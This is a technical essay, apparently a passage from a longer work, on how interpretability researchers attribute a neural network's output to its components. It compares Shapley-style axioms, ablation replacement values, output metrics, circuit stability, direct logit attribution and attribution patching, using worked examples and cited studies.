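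Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no share may be negative if the output never falls as components move towards their actual values. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this along with the total, null and linearity axioms (linearity is a slightly stronger form of additivity) are exactly those that average over paths on which no component moves away from its actual value. This large family still includes moving A first, moving A last and every mixture of the two, so A's share can be anything from 0 to 5.

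Narrowing the family to one method takes more axioms, and different additions lead to different methods. Sundararajan and Najmi compare integrated gradients with Baseline Shapley, the version that switches each input from a fixed baseline to its actual value in one step. They single out integrated gradients with the help of proportionality, which requires the shares to be proportional to the inputs if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. They single out Baseline Shapley with demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its share.

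Two small functions show what each axiom excludes:

- The cube of the sum of two inputs, at 5 and 1, is 216. The straight path divides this into 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46, which violates proportionality.
- The smaller of two inputs, at 5 and 1, is 1. The straight path gives all of it to the second input. If the first input were 0.9 instead of 5, it would get the whole output of 0.9, so raising it to 5 lowers its share to 0 and violates demand monotonicity. Baseline Shapley gives each input 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5, but these figures don't follow from their definition.)

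Both axioms sound reasonable, but no method can satisfy both along with the rest. Lundstrom and colleagues also found a gap in the proof behind these two results, and showed that the result for integrated gradients holds if non-decreasing positivity is assumed. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the method from four different sets of axioms. Having several derivations makes the method look less arbitrary, as it did for the Fisher index, but each derivation needs some axiom that a supporter of Baseline Shapley can reject. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms tend to force similar attributions, which is somewhat reassuring in practice, though the second function above shows that the attributions aren't always similar.

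The axiom that repaired the uniqueness claim for inputs can't simply be imposed on internal neurons. When the input moves in a straight line, an internal neuron's activation can rise and then fall, so its path can double back. Lundstrom and colleagues point this out about conductance, which extends integrated gradients to internal neurons.

### What scores that add up can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone who sees only a feature's score can work out how the model responds to that feature near a particular input. For example, can they tell from the score for income whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan? The paper considers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions,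 one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of moderate size are. Then for any score and any local behaviour, some model has both. No test based on the score can therefore beat random guessing at choosing between two hypotheses. Its guaranteed rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses sum to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

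Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever else the method does. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 5. Another's rises from 0 to 6 at 0.8, then is still falling as it passes through 5 at 1. The feature scores 5 in both models, but a small increase from its actual value raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

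The guarantee concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers made the mistaken inference, concluding from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

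The theorem does not apply to linear models. Users can still use the gradient to answer questions about sufficiently small changes correctly, and can answer questions about larger ones by running the model many times near the input. In one case, for a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90 per cent reliability whether any of ten pixels matters, without false alarms. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a user should define the task first and then measure what it requires.

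Their result is about input features, and about small changes instead of ablation, but a simple example shows the same problem for components. Take three networks whose outputs are 5(a + b − ab), 2.5a + 2.5b and 5ab. In all three, the total is 5 and the Shapley values of A and B are 2.5. Removing A lowers the output by 0 in the first network, 2.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Someone who knows only the Shapley values can't tell how much removing A will lower the output. The Shapley value is therefore a poor substitute for the removal effect, though this doesn't make 2.5 a wrong answer to Shapley's question.

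A more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns disagreement between models instead of between measures. When two features carry nearly the same information, two equally good models may rely on different ones. No single ranking can order the two features and be faithful to both models. A computer has checked the four-line proof. Leaving such pairs unranked avoids the contradiction, as it did for A and C.

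### Causal strength as a difference or in bits

Philosophers and statisticians have tried the axiomatic method on causation in general. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, starts from two conditions:

- The strength of C as a cause of E depends only on two probabilities, that of E after an intervention that brings about C and that of E after one that brings about an alternative to C (generalized difference-making).
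- Suppose E′ can't occur together with E, and C makes no difference to the probability of E′. Then C is exactly as strong a cause of "E or E′" as it is of E (separability of effects).

He proves from these conditions that strength can depend only on the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose activating a head raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves "Berlin" at 0.1. The probability of "Paris or Berlin" then rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The difference is 0.4 in both cases, but the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.3, so a measure based on the ratio violates the second condition.

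How much this settles depends on how one ranks the conditions. In an earlier draft, *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, Sprenger (2016) argued that no single measure can satisfy all the natural constraints, and derived two measures from different sets of them. In the final version he defends the difference measure. Even if he is right, the choice of background remains open, because the difference A makes still depends on how often B is active. Sprenger's theorem supports subtracting one result from the other instead of dividing, but removal and restoration effects are both already calculated by subtraction.

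Dominik Janzing and colleagues measure arrows, the direct links in a causal diagram, in *Quantifying causal influences* (2012). To find the strength of the arrow from X to Y, they cut it and feed Y an independent random copy of X with the same distribution. The strength is the relative entropy (another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the original probabilities and those after the cut. Their postulates include these:

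- If X and Y are the only variables, the strength equals their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.
- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how those causes are distributed.
- The strength is at least the conditional mutual information, which is how much X helps to predict Y when Y's other direct causes are known.
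- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every part of it.

Redundancy shows why the third postulate sets only a minimum. Suppose X is on half the time, Z copies X, and Y is on if either is on. Once Z is known, X adds nothing to the prediction of Y, so the conditional mutual information is zero. But cutting the arrow from X to Y makes Y come on half the time when X and Z are both off, and the arrow's strength is 0.5 bits. The arrow from Z to Y has the same strength, yet the two together have a strength of about 1.2 bits, not 1. Strengths are guaranteed to add up only for arrows with different targets.

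Janzing and colleagues prove that their measure meets the postulates, but not that it is the only one that does. They also didn't intend it as a share of the effect. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains that the strength of an arrow from X doesn't separate information that arises at X from information that X inherits from its own causes. An attention head that only passes on an earlier head's output could therefore have a strong outgoing arrow while contributing nothing of its own.

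## Choosing the replacement value, the inputs and the output metric

A researcher has to choose the replacement values, the inputs and the output metric before applying Shapley's formula or any other. Each choice can change the ranking of the components.

### What to put in a component's place

Suppose a component adds 4 to the output on every input. Replacing its value with zero lowers the output by 4, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, because the average is also 4. Zero ablation measures the effect of removing the component, while mean ablation measures the effect of removing only its response to the input. An engineer who plans to delete the component needs to know that the output will drop by 4, but a researcher looking for the parts that distinguish one prompt from another can ignore this constant contribution.

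*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes a head's output as its average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

Now suppose the component adds 6 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half. On an input where it adds 6, the usual methods give these results:

| Method | Replacement value | Fall in output |
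|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 6 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 2 |
| Resample ablation | Its value on a random input, 6 or 2 | 0 or 4 |
| Gaussian noise | 6 plus a random number | Varies, 0 on average |
| Counterfactual patching | Its value on a chosen contrasting prompt | 0 or 4, depending on the prompt |

Resampling lowers the output by 2 on average, the same as mean ablation. But if the researcher squares each change before averaging, the average is 4 for mean ablation and 8 for resampling. Li and Janson (2024) write in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that only the first three methods remove all information about the current input. A noisy value still depends on the original value, and a contrasting prompt usually shares most of its words with the original prompt.

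Replacing a component's activation with zero or with its mean often gives similar results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on grammar tests in seven language models. In the five models whose average activations were close to zero, the drops in performance under the two methods correlated at 0.99 or higher, but in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.54. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means.

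Values from other prompts can change the ranking much more. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared zeroing a layer's output in GPT-2 small with swapping in its output from another prompt. The model's top prediction after "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" is normally "Yahoo". When they replaced the first MLP layer's output at the last word with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th place. On factual prompts, this layer ranks between 9th and 13th of the model's 24 attention and MLP layers by three standard scores, including zero ablation, but first by their own method. By their measure, swapping the layer's output did more than twice as much damage as zeroing it. On the Mary-and-John task, however, zeroing did more damage than swapping.

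The result of a swap also depends on which prompt supplies the new value. Swapping the first MLP layer had an effect of 0.214 on Guo and colleagues' scale when the two prompts asked for different kinds of fact about different subjects. The effect fell to 0.081 when the prompts asked for the same kind of fact, but only to 0.172 when they shared just the subject, so this layer mostly carries the kind of fact requested. For a late attention layer, sharing the subject made more difference than sharing the kind of fact. The study used two small models and one-word answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

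### Noise against swapped words

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda published an early study of these choices, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring clean activations. One swaps a key word for a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, and the other adds strong random noise to the numbers that represent the word.

When noise was added to the input, the effect of restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls facts. Swapping words instead of adding noise left the peak barely visible. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper result.

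The methods also found different heads on the Mary-and-John task. With probability as the output metric, swapping found one of the three name movers and adding noise found none. Swapping found three of the four "S-inhibition" heads, which stop the name movers from copying the repeated name, and adding noise found two.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the network into a state that never occurred in training. On normal prompts, the name movers directed 58 per cent of their attention to the correct name. After noise, the two names received 26 and 21 per cent. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words whenever a suitable substitute exists.

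The choice of which word to swap also affects which heads are found. Changing the second "John" in the prompt missed most of the name movers, but when the names in the opening clause were changed instead, nearly every technique found all three. The first change keeps both names in the opening clause and alters only which one is the answer. The second replaces the names themselves, which makes heads that copy names easier to find.

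### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson argue that one replacement value has a better claim than the rest. Their method, optimal ablation, holds a component at the constant that damages the network's performance least. If f(x) is the network's normal output on input x, and f(x; a) is its output with the component held at a, then

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(f(x; a), f(x)) over the chosen inputs,

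where L is a loss that grows as the two outputs move apart. The component's score is the average loss at a*. Since no formula gives a*, they start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

The argument for this value is that replacing a component's activation can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. If the activation for the Colosseum replaces the one for the Eiffel Tower, the network loses information about the Eiffel Tower and also receives false evidence for Rome. Only the harm from deleting information reflects what the component was contributing.

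They prove that no replacement that ignores the current input can do less harm than the best constant, a*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss is an average of the constants' losses and can't be lower than the loss for a*. If zero ablation does more harm than optimal ablation, the extra harm must come from the choice of zero, because both methods delete all the information the component carries about the input.

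On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss from optimal ablation was 11 per cent of its loss from zero ablation, 18 per cent of its loss from resampling and 33 per cent of its loss from mean ablation. The proof guarantees only that these figures are at most 100 per cent. If the argument about spoofing is right, most of the loss that the older methods measured on this task was caused by the replacement value.

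Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual patching, which they consider the best of the earlier methods when suitable prompts exist. Optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with it, against 0.59 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling. In another test, when they kept circuits of 1,000 connections and ablated everything else, optimal ablation gave a loss 32 per cent lower than counterfactual patching. The proof doesn't guarantee this result, because counterfactual values can retain useful information about the input.

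They also used optimal ablation to erase the subject of a factual prompt in GPT-2 XL, then restored five attention layers at a time. The best group recovered 43 per cent of the lost probability of the right answer, compared with a peak of 20 per cent when they erased the subject with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered about 2 per cent on average, compared with 7 per cent with noise. Optimal ablation therefore separates a few layers from the rest more clearly, though that doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

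Optimal ablation is a good answer to Li and Janson's question of how well the network could have performed without the component's information, but it doesn't answer every question about importance. The component that always adds 4 scores 0 because its best constant is 4. If C in the running example is active on every input, its best constant is 1 and it also scores 0, although setting it to zero would lower every output by 2.

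The best constant, a*, also depends on the loss. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. The best constant is the mean, 1, for squared error and 0 for absolute error. Researchers disagree about what to compare the ablated network with. Li and Janson use the network's normal output, while *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns its constants from the task loss. A component that causes mistakes can look important by the first standard and harmful by the second.

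Replacing a component with the best constant is also a choice. It suits an engineer who is shrinking a network, because she can keep the constant after deleting the component. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does something similar, estimating the best constant for each unit and removing the units whose replacement should raise the loss least.

Other methods look for the worst case. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) counts a piece of the weights as fully unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same however much of it one removes, alone or together with other unimportant pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests this partly by searching for the permitted removals that do the most damage. In the running example, A and B each have a removal effect of 0, but they can't both be unimportant by this standard, because the search would remove them together and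 lower the output by 5.

### Rare large effects and small constant ones

After measuring how much a component changes the output on each input, a researcher still has to summarise those effects. Suppose component X changes the output by 10 on 1 per cent of inputs and has no effect on the rest, while component Y changes it by 0.2 on every input.

| Summary | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 0.1 | 0.2 |
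| Mean squared effect | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Median effect | 0 | 0.2 |
| Largest effect | 10 | 0.2 |

Y ranks first on the mean and the median, and X ranks first on the other two. The mean is reasonable for someone who cares about the total change over many inputs. An auditor may care more about X, especially if the rare inputs are dangerous requests. Guo and colleagues use the mean square, which gives large effects extra weight and prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling.

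The choice of inputs also matters, to a degree that depends on how the effects are summarised. X overtakes Y on the mean when its special inputs make up more than 2 per cent of the dataset, but on the mean square the threshold is 0.04 per cent. Switching from a dataset of ordinary prompts to one collected to test for dangerous behaviour could therefore change the ranking of the two components on the mean but not on the mean square.

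Sampling is a separate problem. A researcher who tests 100 random prompts has a 37 per cent chance of including none of X's special inputs, in which case X scores 0 on every summary. More prompts would fix this. With 10,000, her estimate of X's mean effect would usually fall between 0.08 and 0.12. But the mean and the mean square would still rank different components first, however many prompts she tested, because they are different quantities.

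### Which change in the output counts

The output metric can reorder components even on a single prompt. Suppose a model that considers only four cities gives these probabilities after "The Eiffel Tower is in", first normally and then with one of three components removed:

| Run | Paris | Rome | Berlin | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Without J | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
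| Without K | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Without L | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Three common metrics each put a different component first:

| Component removed | Fall in Paris–Rome logit difference | Fall in probability of Paris | Kullback–Leibler divergence from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| K | 0.41 | 0 | 0.06 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of Paris and Rome. Removing J halves both, so the ratio stays at 3 to 1. Removing K lowers the ratio to 2 to 1 without changing the probability of Paris. Removing L only swaps the probabilities of Berlin and Madrid, which changes neither of the first two metrics. Only K therefore matters for explaining why the model prefers Paris to Rome, though L matters most if any change to the prediction counts.

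Probability can also hide negative effects, because it can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments on the Mary-and-John task, corrupting the prompt left the correct name with an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a component could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a negative effect meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads known to work against the correct name had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it. When a stronger corruption reduced the starting probability to 0.0005, they missed both heads using probability but still detected both using the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda generally advise against using probability for this reason.

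The right answer's logit alone doesn't show the effect of a component that supports that answer only by lowering the logits of the wrong ones. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) therefore measures the change in the right answer's logit relative to the average change across all the options.

Divergence measures how far the output moved but not in which direction. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) points out that divergence can therefore give a high score to a connection that moves the output away from both the clean and corrupted results. Measuring the divergence from each result and subtracting one from the other shows which result the output is closer to. In that study, this directional version gave nearly the same results as the logit difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) found almost the same heads and neurons whether it measured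 divergence in the output or similarity to an internal pattern. Metrics can therefore agree on real tasks, but a researcher has to check this for each task.

### Scores that vary with the data and the settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard studied how much scores and circuits vary in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first posted in October 2025). They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The tasks were the Mary-and-John task, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and completing a date range with a later year. They scored the connections in each network, combined the scores over a dataset and kept a high-scoring set as the circuit, then repeated this with different data and settings.

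When the effect of replacing each connection in GPT-2 small was calculated exactly, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its mean. With EAP, a faster gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

An average can be estimated fairly precisely even when the standard deviation is half the mean. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error would be about 5 per cent of the mean. Circuits are more sensitive to error, because a small error can move a connection across the cutoff for inclusion.

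Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. When they randomly redrew each dataset 100 times, the average overlap was 0.56, ranging from 0.33 for one Llama model on the date task to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on the verb task. Newly generated datasets and reworded prompts both gave overlaps of about 0.8. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap on redrawn data is above 0.8.

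Some changes of settings made a bigger difference. On the date task in one Llama model, switching from summing the scores to taking their median, and from average replacement values to values from corrupted prompts, changed the circuit almost completely. The two circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared only three, an overlap of 0.09. On the Mary-and-John task, two variants of the method gave circuits of six and nine connections with only one in common. This second case is weaker evidence because neither circuit explained the model well. Each gave a different answer from the full model on more than two thirds of prompts.

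The overlap figures also don't measure how consistently the circuits exclude the same connections. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, but only 464 of them appeared in any of the 330 circuits for the date task, across many changes of settings. Seven appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. So different methods may agree that most of the network is unimportant for a task and still disagree about much of the rest.

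Méloux and colleagues conclude that importance is "not a fixed property of the component", because the score changes with the input and the corrupted prompt. They are right that a component has no importance apart from these. But they also define a definite number to estimate, the average effect over a specified population of inputs and corrupted prompts.

Redrawing the data shows how uncertain we are about that number, and the gap between EAP and the exact calculation is an error in estimating it. Taking a median instead of a sum, or changing the replacement value, changes the quantity we are estimating. Méloux and colleagues say that varying the strength of the noise changes the experimental question. They suggest that researchers might report a distribution over possible circuits instead of a single circuit. This would work well for redrawn data. But if the distribution also mixed replacement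 values, its spread would no longer be a margin of error, just as the gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche price indexes isn't a margin of error for inflation.

Some disagreement between methods is just error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two fast methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on six tasks. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. If both methods are supposed to estimate the effect of patching, a researcher can patch the components, measure the exact effects and see which method's estimates are closer. But the answer may depend on the replacement value. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient methods that did well when the test swapped activations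 did much worse when it set them to zero.

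## Direct contribution, local sensitivity and total effect

Some scores disagree with patching because they measure a different quantity, not because they estimate its effect badly. Suppose a component D has the value d, a later component E reads d and takes the value e = max(0, 4 − 2d), and the output is d + e. In the actual run d is 2, so e is 0 and the output is 2, all of it from D. But setting d to 0 raises both e and the output to 4.

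D is like someone who puts 2 pounds into a collection box and so discourages another donor from giving 4. His direct contribution is 2 pounds, but his total effect is −2 pounds, because the box would have held 4 pounds without him.

| Score | Question | D's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | What did D itself write into the output? | +2 |
| Local sensitivity | What would a small change in D do? | −1 per unit just below 2, +1 per unit just above |
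| Total effect | What difference did D make, once E had responded? | −2 |

### What a component writes into the output

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network multiplies this total by a fixed table of weights to get the logits. If w is the column of weights for "Paris", then, leaving out one complication,

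logit of "Paris" = w · (embedding) + w · (output of component 1) + w · (output of component 2) + …

The embedding is the list of numbers that stands for the input word before the first layer. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. Each term is one component's direct contribution. Researchers call this direct logit attribution, and it takes only one run. The library *reward-lens* does the same for reward models, in which a single column of weights turns the total into a grade.

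These scores add up to the logit because the network itself adds the terms, so no axiom is needed to guarantee it. The output of the running example isn't such a sum, because an "or" joins A and B. In a transformer, some later component G would have to compute the "or" and write the 5. Direct logit attribution would then give 5 to G, 2 to C and 0 to both A and B, although G would have written nothing if A and B had both been inactive. A component that works only through later ones gets a direct contribution of 0, however much the output depends on it.

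LayerNorm, the normalisation step that caused some of the self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's tests, complicates this because its divisor depends on every component. Suppose one component writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and the network divides the total by its length and takes the first number as the logit. The total, (3, 4), has length 5, so the logit is 3/5, or 0.6. Direct logit attribution keeps the divisor at 5, so the first component scores 0.6 and the second scores 0. But without the second component, the total would be (3, 0), with length 3, and the logit would be 1. If the researcher recalculates the divisor, the second component scores 0.6 − 1, or −0.4. The first still scores 0.6, so the recalculated scores add up to 0.2 instead of 0.6.

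Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two calculations for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of text. The average difference was 49 per cent of the average recalculated effect. They also retrained GPT-2 models to work with a fixed divisor, removing normalisation from one place at a time. In the retrained GPT-2 small, the difference was zero. The retrained models predict ordinary text almost as well as the originals, but they are different models, so a component's score in a retrained model need not hold in the original.

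The 49 per cent isn't simply an error in direct logit attribution. The network used the fixed divisor in the actual run, whereas the recalculated divisor comes from a run with the component removed. Someone who wants to know how the network produced its logit therefore has a reason to keep the fixed divisor.

### What a small change would do

A component's gradient is the rate at which the output metric changes for small changes in the component's value. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradients of all the components in one backward pass. In the running example, A's gradient is 5(1 − b). When all three components are active, b is 1 and A's gradient is 0, because B already supplies the 5. When all three are replaced, b is 0 and A's gradient is 5. C's gradient is 2 in both cases.

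For someone who plans to nudge a component slightly, the gradient is exactly the right quantity. Attribution patching uses it to estimate the effect of a much larger change. If a component has the value x and patching would change it by δ, the new value of the metric M is

M(x + δ) = M(x) + M′(x)δ + ½M″(x)δ² + …

Here M′ is the gradient and M″ is the rate at which the gradient changes. Attribution patching estimates the change in M using only the term M′(x)δ. When a component's output is a list of numbers, as it usually is, the method multiplies each number's gradient by that number's change and adds the results.

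Attribution patching is fast because two ordinary runs give the changes for every component at once, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, patching each of the model's 1,200 heads at each position would take 120,000 runs, while attribution patching would take about as much compute as four runs.

In the running example the estimate is exact because the output is linear in each component when the others stay fixed. The two estimates for A are 0, which is its removal effect, and 5, which is its restoration effect. Someone using gradients therefore still has to choose between the two effects.

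The estimate can fail when the output is a nonlinear function of the component's activation. The earlier network with output 5(a + b − a²b) + 2c matches the running example's table. Its gradient with respect to A is 5(1 − 2ab), which equals −5 when all components are active. Attribution patching therefore predicts that removing A would raise the output by 5, but the output would stay the same.

The gradient fails in a different way for D. D's actual value of 2 is exactly where the slope changes from −1 to +1. Common software takes the slope of max(0, x) to be 0 when x is 0, which gives D a gradient of +1 and predicts that setting d to 0 would lower the output by 2. Setting d to 0 actually raises the output by 2. In the run where d is 0, the gradient is −1, which correctly predicts that restoring D lowers the output by 2.

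*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured such errors for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4.

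Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, rather than to curvature in the component's own activation function. They correct for this by calculating the next term, ½M″(x)δ², which takes one more backward pass. For A in the network with the a²b term, this correction is −5, which cancels the false prediction of +5. In GPT-2, the correction moved the misplaced head up to 12th.

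The correction can overshoot when δ is large. For Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task, it raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, though dividing the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18 per cent. A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a useful sign that the estimate may be inaccurate. Using a threshold of 0.3 for this ratio flagged 40 per cent of the components tested in Pythia-410M, including 89 per cent of those with errors above 50 per cent. Only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large, so a flag is a good reason to run the actual patch but doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong.

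Normalisation doesn't seem to be the main source of these errors, because Baroni and colleagues found that removing it didn't make attribution patching more accurate. Nanda found the estimates good for the outputs of individual heads, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer, where patching makes a much larger change. He also says that a backup head may compensate fully when another head is replaced, but not when that head changes only slightly. The gradient estimate is then wrong, but it can help a researcher find a redundant head whose patching effect is close to zero.

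### What happens after later components respond

A gradient includes the effects of a change through every later component it passes through. Attribution patching therefore estimates a total effect, even though it uses the gradient, which describes only a small change. To separate a component's direct effect from its effects through later components, a researcher needs to hold the outputs of those later components fixed.

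Write Y(d, e) for the output when D and E have the values d and e, and E(d) for the value E takes in response to d. Then the effects of changing d from its replacement value of 0 to its actual value of 2 are:

- Total effect: Y(2, E(2)) − Y(0, E(0)) = 2 − 4 = −2.
- Natural direct effect: Y(2, E(0)) − Y(0, E(0)) = 6 − 4 = 2.
- Natural indirect effect: Y(0, E(2)) − Y(0, E(0)) = 0 − 4 = −4.

For the natural direct effect, D changes while E keeps its original value. For the natural indirect effect, D stays at its replacement value while E takes the value it would have if D had changed. Both calculations require a combination of values that the network wouldn't produce by itself, but a researcher can set those values and run the rest of the network.

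Here the two parts sum to the total because the output is the sum of d and e. If the output were d × e and E copied D, changing d from 0 to 2 would raise the output from 0 to 4. The natural direct effect would be 2 × 0 = 0 and the natural indirect effect 0 × 2 = 0, so neither part would account for any of the change. In the actual run, where d = 2, blocking either route alone would lower the output by the full 4. Splitting the total into direct and indirect effects therefore raises the same problem as removal and restoration whenever the two routes interact.

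A transformer's logits are a sum of its components' contributions once the divisor in the final normalization is fixed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) show in *The Hydra Effect* that direct logit attribution under this condition measures a layer's direct effect, while ablation measures its total effect. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, because ablation removes what the layer wrote and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In their 7-billion-parameter model, the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, and the two were only weakly correlated except in the late layers. Much of the gap came from self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the ablation.

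Direct and total measurements sometimes give similar results. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied a head that continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday". With resampled replacement values, this behaviour made up 33 per cent of the head's helpful effect on prediction by direct effect and 30 per cent by total effect. These figures are shares, so they could be similar even if the direct effect were much larger than the total effect.

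### Two reward models

The 2026 study of *reward-lens* reports a much sharper disagreement. It compared direct contributions with patching effects for 64 components, the attention and MLP layers of the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM. The rank correlation between the sizes of the two scores averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so components with larger direct contributions did not tend to have larger patching effects.

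On one test of helpfulness in Skywork, the last three MLP layers made the largest direct contributions, up to 5.6 units of reward for the final layer. But their patching effects were close to zero. The first MLP layer had the largest patching effect, 30.3 units. Early layers tend to have larger patching effects because more components come after them and can depend on their output.

The averages are weak evidence about the two models in general. Each covers three correlations, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and each correlation comes from a single preference pair (a prompt with a better and a worse answer). The correlations range from −0.445 to −0.067 for Skywork and from −0.282 to +0.125 for ArmoRM. Testing 64 components on one pair doesn't show how much the correlation would vary on other pairs.

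The study attributes the near-zero effects of late MLP layers to redundancy, with parallel routes making up for the missing layer. This can't explain the result for the final MLP layer, because no later component can respond to the change. Apart from normalisation, the final layer's total effect should equal the difference between its direct contributions to the two answers.

The patching procedure may be responsible. The two answers often differ in length, and the library swaps activations only at positions that both sequences have. The model reads the grade from the last position. If the preferred answer is longer, its last position keeps its own activations, and swapping the final MLP layer elsewhere can't change the grade. Alternatively, the layer may contribute about the same amount to both answers, so swapping would make little difference. Patching the last position separately would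 help distinguish these explanations.

### Whether only total effects are causal

*reward-lens* calls direct attribution "purely observational" and counts only patching as causal evidence. This caution is justified because people usually want a causal claim to tell them what will happen if they intervene, and using D's direct contribution to predict the effect of removing D gives the wrong sign.

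But the direct contribution correctly predicts a different intervention. Suppose a researcher removes d from the final sum but lets E still read d as 2. E stays at 0 and the output falls from 2 to 0, as a direct contribution of 2 implies. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) runs this kind of experiment on neurons in GPT-2, altering only the path from a neuron to the logits. The results differed from those of direct attribution only in size. Altering ten neurons together had the same effect as the sum of their separate direct effects.

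A researcher with a network's weights can calculate a component's direct contribution without intervening on anything. She knows the equation that produces the output and can see the component's term in it, so she can work out what removing that term would do, just as someone can work out the effect of taking one item off a bill. In epidemiology, the lack of an intervention would be a serious objection to a causal claim, because observing that two things go together doesn't show whether either causes the other.

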